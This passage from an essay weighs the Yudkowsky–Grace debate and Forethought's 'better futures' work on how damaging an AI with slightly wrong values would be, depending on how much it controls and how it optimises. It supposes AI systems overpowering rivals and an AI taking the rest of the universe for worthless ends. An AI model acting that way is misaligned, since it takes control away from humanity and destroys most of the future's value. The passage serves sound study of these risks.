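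However, people may still be likely to reach a small target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill had earlier estimated that, if humanity survives, the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential on average, and he revised his view because of the arguments in the sequel. But Forethought also thinks a mostly great future is unlikely if nobody aims for what is good overall, which is close to Yudkowsky's warning.

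A future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible value can still be good for those who live in it. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse notes that even our own world, without all its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future. A future worth one part in 100,000 of the best therefore need not be barren, though it might sound that way.

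### What divides the two sides?

The harm done by the mind without boredom depends on how much it controls. Viewers would see too many repeats if it chose the programmes for one television channel, but if it controlled the whole future, the same gap in its values could leave almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with the second case, while Grace expects many AI systems to remain closer to the first. They could therefore agree about an AI's values and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

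The channel's output would also depend on how the AI chose programmes. If it imitated human schedulers, it would inherit much of the variety that viewers enjoy, even without valuing variety. If it searched every possible programme for the highest score, nothing would preserve that variety. By Turner's argument, an agent that knows its judgement is unreliable has a reason to avoid such a search, but competition or further training could push it back towards one. Experiments can help by testing whether more capable systems search for extreme solutions more often.

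Other agents may also limit the damage. Viewers can change the channel, and a rival can offer something new. Grace points out that even very bad people usually behave tolerably because it is in their interest, though she expects incentives to work less well on more capable AI systems. A world with many AI systems is safer if they make different mistakes and none can overpower the rest. If they all learned from the same data and all undervalued novelty, competition between them might not restore it.

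Even researchers who agreed about all this could disagree about how good the result would be. A future in which people live long, comfortable lives on Earth while an AI uses the rest of the universe for something worthless might look like a success to someone worried about extinction. On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, that future would lose almost all of its potential value. Experiments can help predict whether such a future is likely, but they can't settle how much of a loss it would be.
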